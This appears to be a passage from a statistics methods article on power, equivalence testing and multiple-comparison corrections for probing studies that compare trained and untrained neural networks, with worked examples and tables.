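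A simulation can't make up for a tiny pilot. If it resamples five pilot scores, an outlier among them will be drawn a fifth of the time, while outliers that the pilot missed will never appear. Resampling n scores also reduces the variance to (n − 1)/n of the sample variance, which is a third too low with three seeds. Multiplying the centred scores by √(n/(n − 1)) corrects the variance, but we can still learn almost nothing about the shape of the distribution from three scores. It is safer to simulate from several plausible distributions, or from a public collection with many seeds.

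### How many probing examples are needed

The number of test examples determines how precisely a study measures a probe's performance. The number of training examples affects how well the probe learns, so changing it can change the gap between trained and untrained networks.

An early attempt to calculate both came from Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*. Their method starts with a small pilot that compares two setups, such as the same probe on two encoders. If the accuracies are R₁ and R₂, the recommended number of training examples is

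N = 2 ln(2F/δ) / (|R₁ − R₂|/2)²

where F is the number of different probes that the computer could represent and δ = 10⁻⁸ is the accepted probability of failure. The formula comes from a theoretical limit on the difference in accuracy between the probe that best fits a finite training set and the best possible probe of the same type. The aim is to make that difference smaller than half the observed gap between the setups, so that their ranking doesn't change.

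Zhu and colleagues checked the recommendations by simulation. They repeatedly sampled test items, ran McNemar's test and counted how often the result was significant. McNemar's test uses only the items that exactly one of the two probes gets right. The ranges in the table cover pilots of five different sizes.

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | Recommended training examples | Size that gave 80% power |
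|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and a version damaged by training on scrambled text (swapped words) | 0.088 to 0.149 | 17,000 to 50,000 | 1,024 training, 256 test |
| BERT and averaged word vectors (tense) | 0.009 to 0.049 | 158,000 to 4.6 million | 16,384 training, 4,096 test |
| Linear probe and small neural network, both on BERT (swapped words) | 0.007 to 0.022 | 0.8 to 7.8 million | Not reached with 65,536 training, 16,384 test |

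The recommendations were far larger than necessary in the first two comparisons. They were also unstable, because N depends on the square of a difference that a pilot study measures poorly.

The formula also contains a counting error. A probe with 769 weights, each with 2³² possible values, has (2³²)⁷⁶⁹ possible versions, but Zhu and colleagues used 2³² × 769. Correcting the count raises a recommendation for the damaged version of BERT from about 22,000 examples to almost 8 million. Their figures therefore lack the guarantees that the theory was supposed to provide, and their simulations are the more useful part of the method.

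A simpler calculation works for test items when two probes share a test set. If exactly one of the two probes is right on a share d of the items, the number needed to detect a difference in accuracy is approximately

m = 2.8² × d / gap²

With d = 0.10, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 2,000 test items, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 8,000. The result applies only to the two networks compared.

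In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers. With 1 to 10 positive examples, using hundreds or thousands of negative examples instead of an equal number raised the average AUC of their five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. Probes on larger language models usually needed fewer positive examples.

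These results do not cover untrained networks, but they support Zhang and Bowman's finding that the amount of training data affects the gap between two networks' scores. A probing study should therefore fix the number of training examples before comparing scores, or report the gap at several training-set sizes. Otherwise a researcher could choose the size that gives the largest gap.

### More items can't replace more networks

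A finite test set of m items adds σ_D²/m to the variance of the gap, where σ_D measures how much the benefit of training varies between items. The number of networks and the number of items therefore each limit how small a gap a study can detect, and increasing one can't remove the limit set by the other. Suppose again that σ_T is 2 percentage points and σ_D is 40 points. With three trained seeds, the minimum detectable gap stays above 3.2 points even with unlimited test items. With 2,000 test items, it stays above 2.5 points even with unlimited networks.

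Counting test items as if they were networks can make a study seem more sensitive than it is. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, treating three seeds tested on 128 tasks each as 384 independent comparisons gives a minimum detectable effect of about 7 points. For t-tests on three pairs of runs, the minimum detectable effect ranged from 7.8 to 36.4 points across six comparisons. The paper calls the pooled figure optimistic because the training runs varied.

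Conversely, as Knopov and Shvai explain, a shared test set may happen to favour one method, and adding seeds neither shrinks this advantage nor reveals it in the variation between runs. Resampling the items can estimate the size of the advantage for new items of the same kind, but it can't show what would happen on a different benchmark.

If a claim concerns only one fixed test set, the σ_D²/m term disappears. Including it anyway can lead to training many more networks than necessary. On one of the MultiBERTs tasks, all 25 networks correctly classified 82% of the items, so their accuracies varied less than they would have if each network had been tested on an independent sample of items. Knopov and Shvai calculated that adding the usual sampling error of each accuracy to the observed spread would have raised the required number of runs per method from 5 to 20.

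### Power calculated from the observed gap

After a non-significant result, researchers sometimes calculate the study's power by treating the observed gap as the true one. This adds no information beyond the p-value, because both depend only on the observed gap divided by its standard error. In the normal approximation, a result with p = 0.05 has an "observed power" of about 50%, and any non-significant result has less, so researchers could attribute every null result to low power.

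In the running example, Welch's test would detect a true gap of 0.05 about 99% of the time on target B but only about 10% of the time on target C. Observed power hides this difference. It is about 28% for target B and 19% for target C, so both tests look weak.

Nugent and Deng's simulation comes close to making the same mistake. They ran it after seeing the results, and their assumed ratio of 1.5 lies between two of the ratios they had observed, 1.40 and 1.63. The simulation is therefore weak as an explanation of the original result, but it was more useful for planning a larger experiment, which they later ran.

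*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) uses the minimum detectable effect to decide how many seeds are needed to tell apart language models playing games. For each number of seeds, it calculates the fraction of gaps between models that the design could detect. A probing study could do the same for its targets, but should use the smallest gap of interest for each target instead of the observed gaps, which already contain the noise that the calculation is meant to account for.

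Gelman and Carlin object to planning a study around the smallest important effect, because it may be much larger than any realistic effect. A study with 80% power to detect a gap of 0.05 will probably find no difference if training typically produces gaps of 0.01. The smallest important gap is right for judging whether a null result would be informative, but predicting whether the study will find a difference requires a realistic estimate from other research.

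### Significant gaps from weak designs are too large

Low power also distorts significant results. Suppose the true gap on target C is 0.05 and its standard error is known to be 0.093. An observed gap must be at least 0.18 to be significant, more than three times the true value. Significant estimates would average about 4.5 times the true gap in absolute size, and about 7% would have the wrong sign.

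Gelman and Carlin call the first figure the exaggeration ratio, or Type M error (M for magnitude), and the second the Type S error rate (S for sign). With 80% power, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12. In one of their examples, a study of voting preferences reported a difference of 17 percentage points with a standard error of 8.1. If the true difference was 2 points, which they considered a generous guess, the study's power was 6%. Significant estimates would then average 9.7 times the size of the true difference, and 24% of them would have the wrong sign.

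A probing study that tests dozens of targets with three trained seeds and highlights the significant ones is especially likely to exaggerate their gaps. Standardising the gaps can make the exaggeration worse, because Welch's test is more likely to be significant when the three trained scores happen to lie close together, and dividing by their standard deviation then inflates the gap further. Reporting the gaps for all targets avoids selecting on significance.

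Gelman and Carlin provide a short program, retrodesign(), for these calculations. It takes the degrees of freedom as an input, but its approximation is poor for very small samples. With two degrees of freedom and a true effect of 2.8 standard errors, it gives a power of about 15%, whereas the exact value for a t-test is 35%. With three seeds, simulating the planned test is safer.

The method has also attracted criticism. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, admitted that he doesn't typically use these tools, because they still summarise results by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, contrasts this with the original paper, which recommends the calculations both before and after data collection. The dispute is about whether researchers should use Type S and M errors routinely. Either way, publishing only the significant results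 of a low-powered study inflates the average reported gap.

Running new seeds is a direct way to check an estimate. In Nugent and Deng's replication, the error ratio went from 1.63 to 1.62 against standard training and from 1.40 to 1.35 against the best competing method. The new estimates were close to the original ones, which had not been selected for significance, since neither comparison was significant with five seeds.

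## Telling an informative null from an underpowered target

In the running example, neither target B nor target C shows a significant gap between trained and untrained networks, but the interval is narrow for B and very wide for C. Calling both results "not significant" hides the fact that the study measured B's gap well and found it to be small, but could hardly measure C's gap at all.

Researchers often treat both informative nulls and non-significant results from underpowered targets as evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal. Almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

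### Testing whether a gap is too small to matter

No test can show that a gap is exactly zero, but a test can show that it is smaller than a chosen value. Statisticians call this equivalence testing. The researcher first fixes the smallest gap of interest, Δ, which is the smallest gap that would matter to the claim. The usual procedure then consists of two one-sided tests, one against a gap of −Δ and one against a gap of Δ:

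t_L = (gap + Δ) / SE

t_U = (gap − Δ) / SE

The standard error and degrees of freedom are the same as for Welch's interval. If t_L is high enough to reject gaps of −Δ or below, and t_U is low enough to reject gaps of Δ or above, the researcher can conclude that the true gap lies between the two limits. Both tests must reject, so each can use the 5% level without a correction for multiple testing.

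Let Δ be 0.05. On target B, the gap is 0.01 and the standard error is 0.0073, so t_L is 8.2 and t_U is −5.5. The larger of the two p-values is 0.0014, which rules out a gap of 0.05 in either direction. On target C, the observed gap of 0.10 is above 0.05, so the test against the upper limit can't succeed.

Equivalently, both tests succeed if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in a single tail. Welch's intervals are slightly too narrow with three trained seeds, so a cautious researcher could require the 95% interval to lie within those bounds too, as it does on target B.

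The equivalence limits should be in raw units such as R² or accuracy. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, explains that limits set in standard deviations bias the test, because the researcher has to convert them using a standard deviation estimated from the same data. Such limits would also differ in raw size between targets, since one standard deviation across untrained networks is 0.02 on target B and 0.15 on target C.

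### Four verdicts

Combining the equivalence test with the ordinary test against zero gives four possible verdicts.

| | 90% interval lies inside −Δ to Δ | 90% interval extends beyond −Δ or Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval excludes zero | Separated but negligible | Separated |
| 95% interval includes zero | Informative null | Unresolved |

With Δ at 0.05, the three targets in the running example receive three different verdicts.

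| Target | Gap | 95% interval | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.08 to 0.22 | 0.10 to 0.20 | Separated |
| B | 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.03 | −0.005 to 0.025 | Informative null |
| C | 0.10 | −0.22 to 0.42 | −0.13 to 0.33 | Unresolved |

"Separated" means only that the gap isn't zero and may be large enough to matter. To claim that it is large enough, the researcher needs a minimum-effect test, which requires the whole interval to lie beyond Δ. Target A passes because its 95% interval starts at 0.08.

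*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an example in which the conclusion about a difference depends on sample size. Two groups differ by 0.32 points on a mood scale, and the researchers consider any difference under 0.5 too small to matter. With 15 people per group, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.99 to 0.35, so the result is unresolved. With 200 people per group and the same means, the interval runs from −0.498 to −0.142. The difference is now significant, but the interval excludes differences of 0.5 or more, so the result is separated but negligible.

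The chapter advises always stating the limits rather than writing that there was "no effect" or that two groups were "similar". The results for the running example could read as follows. The second row uses a hypothetical gap of 0.025 on target B, with the same standard error.

| Verdict | Model sentence |
|---|---|
| Separated (A) | Trained networks scored 0.15 higher in R² than untrained ones (95% interval 0.08 to 0.22), which is more than our smallest gap of interest, 0.05. |
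| Separated but negligible (B, if the gap had been 0.025) | Trained networks scored 0.025 higher in R² (95% interval 0.006 to 0.044), which is less than our smallest gap of interest, 0.05. |
| Informative null (B) | We found no significant gap, and the data rule out one of 0.05 or more in either direction (gap 0.01, 90% interval −0.005 to 0.025). |
| Unresolved (C) | We can't tell whether training changed this score by 0.05 or more (gap 0.10, 95% interval −0.22 to 0.42). |

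### Checks before looking at the trained scores

Researchers can predict many unresolved results by checking only the labels and the untrained networks. If they do this before probing the trained seeds, the trained results can't influence which targets they judge unreliable.

| Check | What it requires | Reason to flag the target |
|---|---|---|
| Target variance, or number of items in the rarer class | Labels | A few test items could decide the score |
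| Headroom | Predictors fitted to the input | Training has little room to raise the score |
| Untrained spread | Random initialisations | Scores vary by much more than the smallest gap of interest |
| Minimum detectable gap | Both spreads and the planned numbers of networks | It exceeds the smallest gap of interest |

The first two checks catch problems that an equivalence test would miss. If even a perfect probe could score only 0.43 on target B, where untrained networks already average 0.40, the interval would still lie inside the equivalence limits, but we would learn little about the networks from the null result.

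To calculate the minimum detectable gap, the researcher needs a value for the trained spread, which isn't available yet. They can take one from an earlier study or a public collection of trained seeds, or assume that trained networks vary as much as untrained ones. Under that assumption, with three trained seeds and 20 random initialisations, the minimum detectable gap is about 2.9 times the untrained spread. That minimum gap is 0.06 for targets A and B and 0.44 for target C.

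All three targets would therefore get a flag, though A and B only narrowly. A fourth trained seed would lower their minimum detectable gap to about 0.04. Target C would need nearly 80 trained seeds, even with 1,000 random initialisations. The researcher would do better to look for the cause of its large spread, such as a small test set.

A flag is only a forecast of low power, so whether a null is informative depends on the interval. Target B produced an informative null despite its flag, because its trained scores varied half as much as the researcher had assumed. With only three seeds, the low variation could be luck. But Student's t-test, which estimates the variation mostly from the 20 untrained networks, gives a 90% interval of −0.01 to 0.03, still well inside the limits.

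The researcher should also check whether the design could produce an informative null. Lakens points out that in a small study, the interval may always be too wide to fit within the limits. With the spreads observed on target C, even a measured gap of zero would have a 90% interval of −0.23 to 0.23. An informative null also takes slightly more data than detecting a gap of Δ. In the normal approximation, Δ has to be 2.9 standard errors for an 80% chance of an informative null, compared with 2.8 for the same chance of detecting the gap. The 2.9 assumes that the true gap is zero, and any other true gap inside the limits raises it.

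Flagged targets should stay in the results table, with their scores and intervals. Removing them would hide how many questions the study couldn't answer and discard data that someone could later combine with data from other studies.

The flag should also stay when the trained and untrained networks are clearly separated. Significant gaps from weak designs tend to overestimate the true gap, and on a target that barely varies, one or two test items can produce the whole gap. Target A is a mild case. Its interval is far enough from zero to support the verdict, but a gap of 0.03 with the same spreads would have been unresolved. Readers who see only the verdict for A might assume the study could have detected a gap that small.

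### Positive controls

A positive control is a comparison where the researcher expects a difference and checks whether the design can detect it. Dobhal and Singh included one in their study of synthetic training images of camouflaged animals. They mainly wanted to know whether choosing images by the network's uncertainty worked better than choosing them at random. With eight seeds per method, the two methods differed by 0.0024 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the 0.0069 they required to count a difference as real.

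To check that their design could detect a difference, the researchers trained a baseline that they expected to do clearly worse, with no added images and only one round of training. With three seeds per method, the uncertainty-based method beat the baseline by 0.0197, which was 3.3 times the threshold for that comparison. It did better than the baseline in every seed.

The control rules out some serious failures, such as a scoring program that gives every network nearly the same result. But Dobhal and Singh caution that it doesn't show whether their design could have detected an effect as small as 0.0024. The control's threshold was 0.0060, more than twice that.

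A control with a gap close to the smallest gap of interest would be more useful. A researcher could add a faint copy of the target to the activations of a few untrained networks, just strong enough to raise their scores by 0.05, and compare them with the other untrained networks. This would test whether the probes and the analysis can detect a gap of that size. It wouldn't reproduce the variation between trained seeds, so it can't replace a power calculation.

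Dobhal and Singh also ran equivalence tests after seeing their results, with limits of ±0.005. None of their comparisons passed with three seeds per method. With eight seeds, 5 of 16 passed, but the main comparison did not (p = 0.10). Their original rule had labelled all 16 gaps "within noise". Applying the four verdicts to their published intervals would give five informative nulls, ten unresolved results and one separation. With 16 comparisons, that one separation could easily be due to chance.

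### Intervals instead of ties

Chen (2026), in *Self-supervised behavior encoders rarely beat a training-free baseline*, compared networks that represent the movements of animals and people from tracked body positions. A simple classifier then predicts behaviours such as attacking or chasing from the networks' activations. Chen reported a 95% interval for nearly every gap between methods, and called a gap "not resolved" if its interval included zero, because such an interval doesn't show that the two methods are equal.

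The last column of the table shows which of the four verdicts applies if the smallest gap of interest is 2 points. Chen didn't set a threshold, so the 2-point figure is only for illustration.

| Comparison | Gap in points (95% interval) | Chen's reading | Verdict with Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| hBehaveMAE, pretrained minus random, pairs of mice | 16.2 (9.4 to 26.6) | Pretraining helps | Separated |
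| hBehaveMAE, pretrained minus random, simulated basketball player | 4.3 (4.1 to 4.6) | Pretraining helps | Separated |
| BAMS, trained minus random, pairs of mice | −0.6 (−1.4 to 0.5) | Not resolved | Informative null |
| Training-free summary minus hBehaveMAE, new mouse behaviours | −2.5 (−6.5 to 0.2) | Not resolved | Unresolved |

The last two gaps have the same label in the study, but the interval for the first excludes a difference of 2 points, while the interval for the second includes one of 6. Readers can tell the two apart because Chen published the intervals.

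The intervals for hBehaveMAE come from resampling the test data with the networks' weights held fixed, so they measure how much the gap might change with new videos of mice, but not with new training runs. Leaving out training variation probably matters little for the mice, because in a related comparison, resampling the training seeds together with the 19 test videos only widened the interval from 3.0–8.4 to 2.7–8.5.

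Seed variance could matter a lot for the basketball player. The interval for the benefit of pretraining, 4.1 to 4.6, is narrow because there are 680 test episodes, but it describes a single pretrained network. On the mice, three training seeds of hBehaveMAE scored between 73.8 and 75.9. If seeds vary by a similar amount on the basketball data, the benefit could easily fall outside that interval for a network pretrained with another seed.

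Some of the 16.2 points may also come from the classifier, because Chen used the same ridge penalty for pretrained and random networks, which can put random ones at a disadvantage. The gap was still 13.9 points (8.7 to 21.8) when the classifier was a small network that combined neighbouring moments and received rescaled activations, so the penalty can't explain most of the difference.

The BAMS comparison used that same kind of small network as its readout. All five random networks scored higher than all four trained ones, and a rank test on the seeds alone would give a two-sided p-value of 0.016 in favour of the random networks. But resampling the 19 test videos as well as the seeds widened the interval for the difference enough to include zero.

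### Many targets and layers

A study that probes 30 targets at 12 layers runs 360 tests. If training had no effect on any target at any layer, about 18 tests would still be significant at the 5% level.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 360 tests, each p-value would have to be at most 0.05/360, or 1/7,200. For a single trained network compared with B random initialisations, the smallest one-sided Monte Carlo p-value is 1/(B + 1), so the test needs at least 7,199 initialisations. A two-sided test needs 14,399. At the speed that Kutluozen and colleagues reported for DINOv3, running 20,000 images through 7,199 untrained networks would take about 36 hours on one GPU, and the researcher would then have to fit 2.6 million probes.

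Leaving out the 1 in the numerator of the Monte Carlo formula is not a valid way around this. It can produce a p-value of zero, which stays zero after any correction, and Phipson and Smyth single this out as the most worrying consequence of reporting zeros.

The maximum-statistic method, or maxT, needs far fewer random networks because it uses the same ones for every target and layer. For one trained network, it works as follows:

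1. Run all 360 probes on the trained network and on each of the B random ones.
2. For each combination of target and layer, express the B + 1 scores as standard deviations from their common mean.
3. For each random network, keep only the largest of its 360 values, ignoring the sign.
4. For each combination, calculate the trained network's corrected p-value as (1 + number of random networks whose largest value is at least as far from zero as the trained value) / (B + 1).

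If training had no effect on any score, the trained network's largest value would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 networks' largest values. The chance of any false positive among the 360 tests is therefore at most 5%. With 99 random networks, the smallest possible corrected p-value is 0.01, and reaching 0.05 requires at least 19.

The method also benefits from correlations between tests. A random network with an unusually high score at layer 6 will often have one at layer 7 too. If scores always rose and fell together across the 12 layers, the 360 tests would amount to only 30. The Bonferroni correction doesn't account for this, but the distribution of largest values does. All of a random network's scores must come from the same draw of weights, because drawing new networks for each target would remove the correlations.

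Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, illustrates the gain from maxT with data on five car models. The example tests ten variables for a correlation with fuel economy, using all 120 ways of shuffling the data and a 10% level. The smallest Bonferroni-corrected p-value is 1/6, so nothing is significant, but maxT finds two correlations. On a larger dataset, maxT finds 74 effects, compared with 53 for Holm's method, an improved version of Bonferroni.

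Hemerik also describes a stepwise version, which removes the significant tests and repeats the procedure on the rest with a lower threshold. In a probing study, this requires the stronger assumption that, where training had no effect, the trained network's scores are related to one another in the same way as a random network's. Training could change those relationships even if it doesn't affect the individual scores.

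Having several trained seeds reduces the number of random initialisations needed to meet a Bonferroni-corrected threshold. With three trained seeds, the rank test can reach 1/7,200 with 34 random initialisations, or 43 if the test is two-sided, but every trained seed must outperform every random one.

Choosing one layer in advance also helps because it reduces the 360 tests to 30, but picking the best layer afterwards doesn't. Chen named 14 primary comparisons, corrected those with Holm's method and described all others as exploratory. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by 14, the next by 13 and so on, and stops at the first adjusted value that isn't significant.

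Informative nulls also need a correction for multiple comparisons, because each has up to a 5% chance of missing a gap of Δ. Target B's p-value of 0.0014 would barely remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 30 targets, and would not after a correction for 360.

### Objections to thresholds and flags

One could object that the smallest gap of interest is arbitrary. In medicine, patients' reports can sometimes supply a threshold. According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, people with back pain report feeling slightly better after a change of about 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale. Probing has no equivalent to these reports. A researcher might choose a tenth of the headroom, or a fraction of the gap in an earlier study, but other choices would be just as defensible.

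The equivalence margin can be a matter of judgement as long as it doesn't depend on the results. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, show that a researcher who chooses the margin after seeing the data can always declare equivalence. If the 90% interval is −0.2 to 0.5, for example, a margin of ±0.51 is wide enough. Declaring the margin in advance, for example in a dated public file, prevents this.

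Declaring a threshold in advance doesn't make it reasonable. Campbell and Gustafson describe two trials of the blood thinner ximelagatran that met their planned limit of 2 percentage points in the rate of strokes and similar events. The regulator's advisers later judged the limit too generous, which contributed to the drug's rejection. For an inhaled insulin, the researchers had set no limit, but the regulator accepted the result because it met the standard limit for insulins. Campbell and Gustafson recommend asking an independent party to set the threshold, since researchers have an incentive to choose one that suits them.

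Lakens suggests that researchers without a better basis set their limits at the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. This would be a poor way to decide whether a null is informative, because target C would qualify: its 90% interval reaches only 0.33, and its minimum detectable gap is 0.44. Lakens acknowledges that such wide limits mainly show how little a small study can rule out.

Publishing the intervals makes the choice of threshold matter less, because readers can apply their own. The 95% interval for Dobhal and Singh's main comparison runs from −0.0020 to 0.0067. It excludes 0.0142, the improvement they had reproduced for the method they built on, so the result is an informative null for effects of that size. But the interval includes 0.005, so the result doesn't settle whether there is an improvement that small.

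Another objection is that a researcher who hoped training would make a target easier to read could use the flag to dismiss a disappointing null as underpowered. Lakens notes that researchers can always claim a true effect exists but is too small for their study to detect, which would make the original claim impossible to refute.

Setting the flags before seeing the trained scores removes most of this freedom. Dobhal and Singh saved dated records of their decision rules before running the experiments they governed, and a probing study could save its list of flagged targets in the same way. A narrow interval is still informative when the target is flagged. Target B is flagged, but its data still rule out the claim that training raised its score by 0.05.
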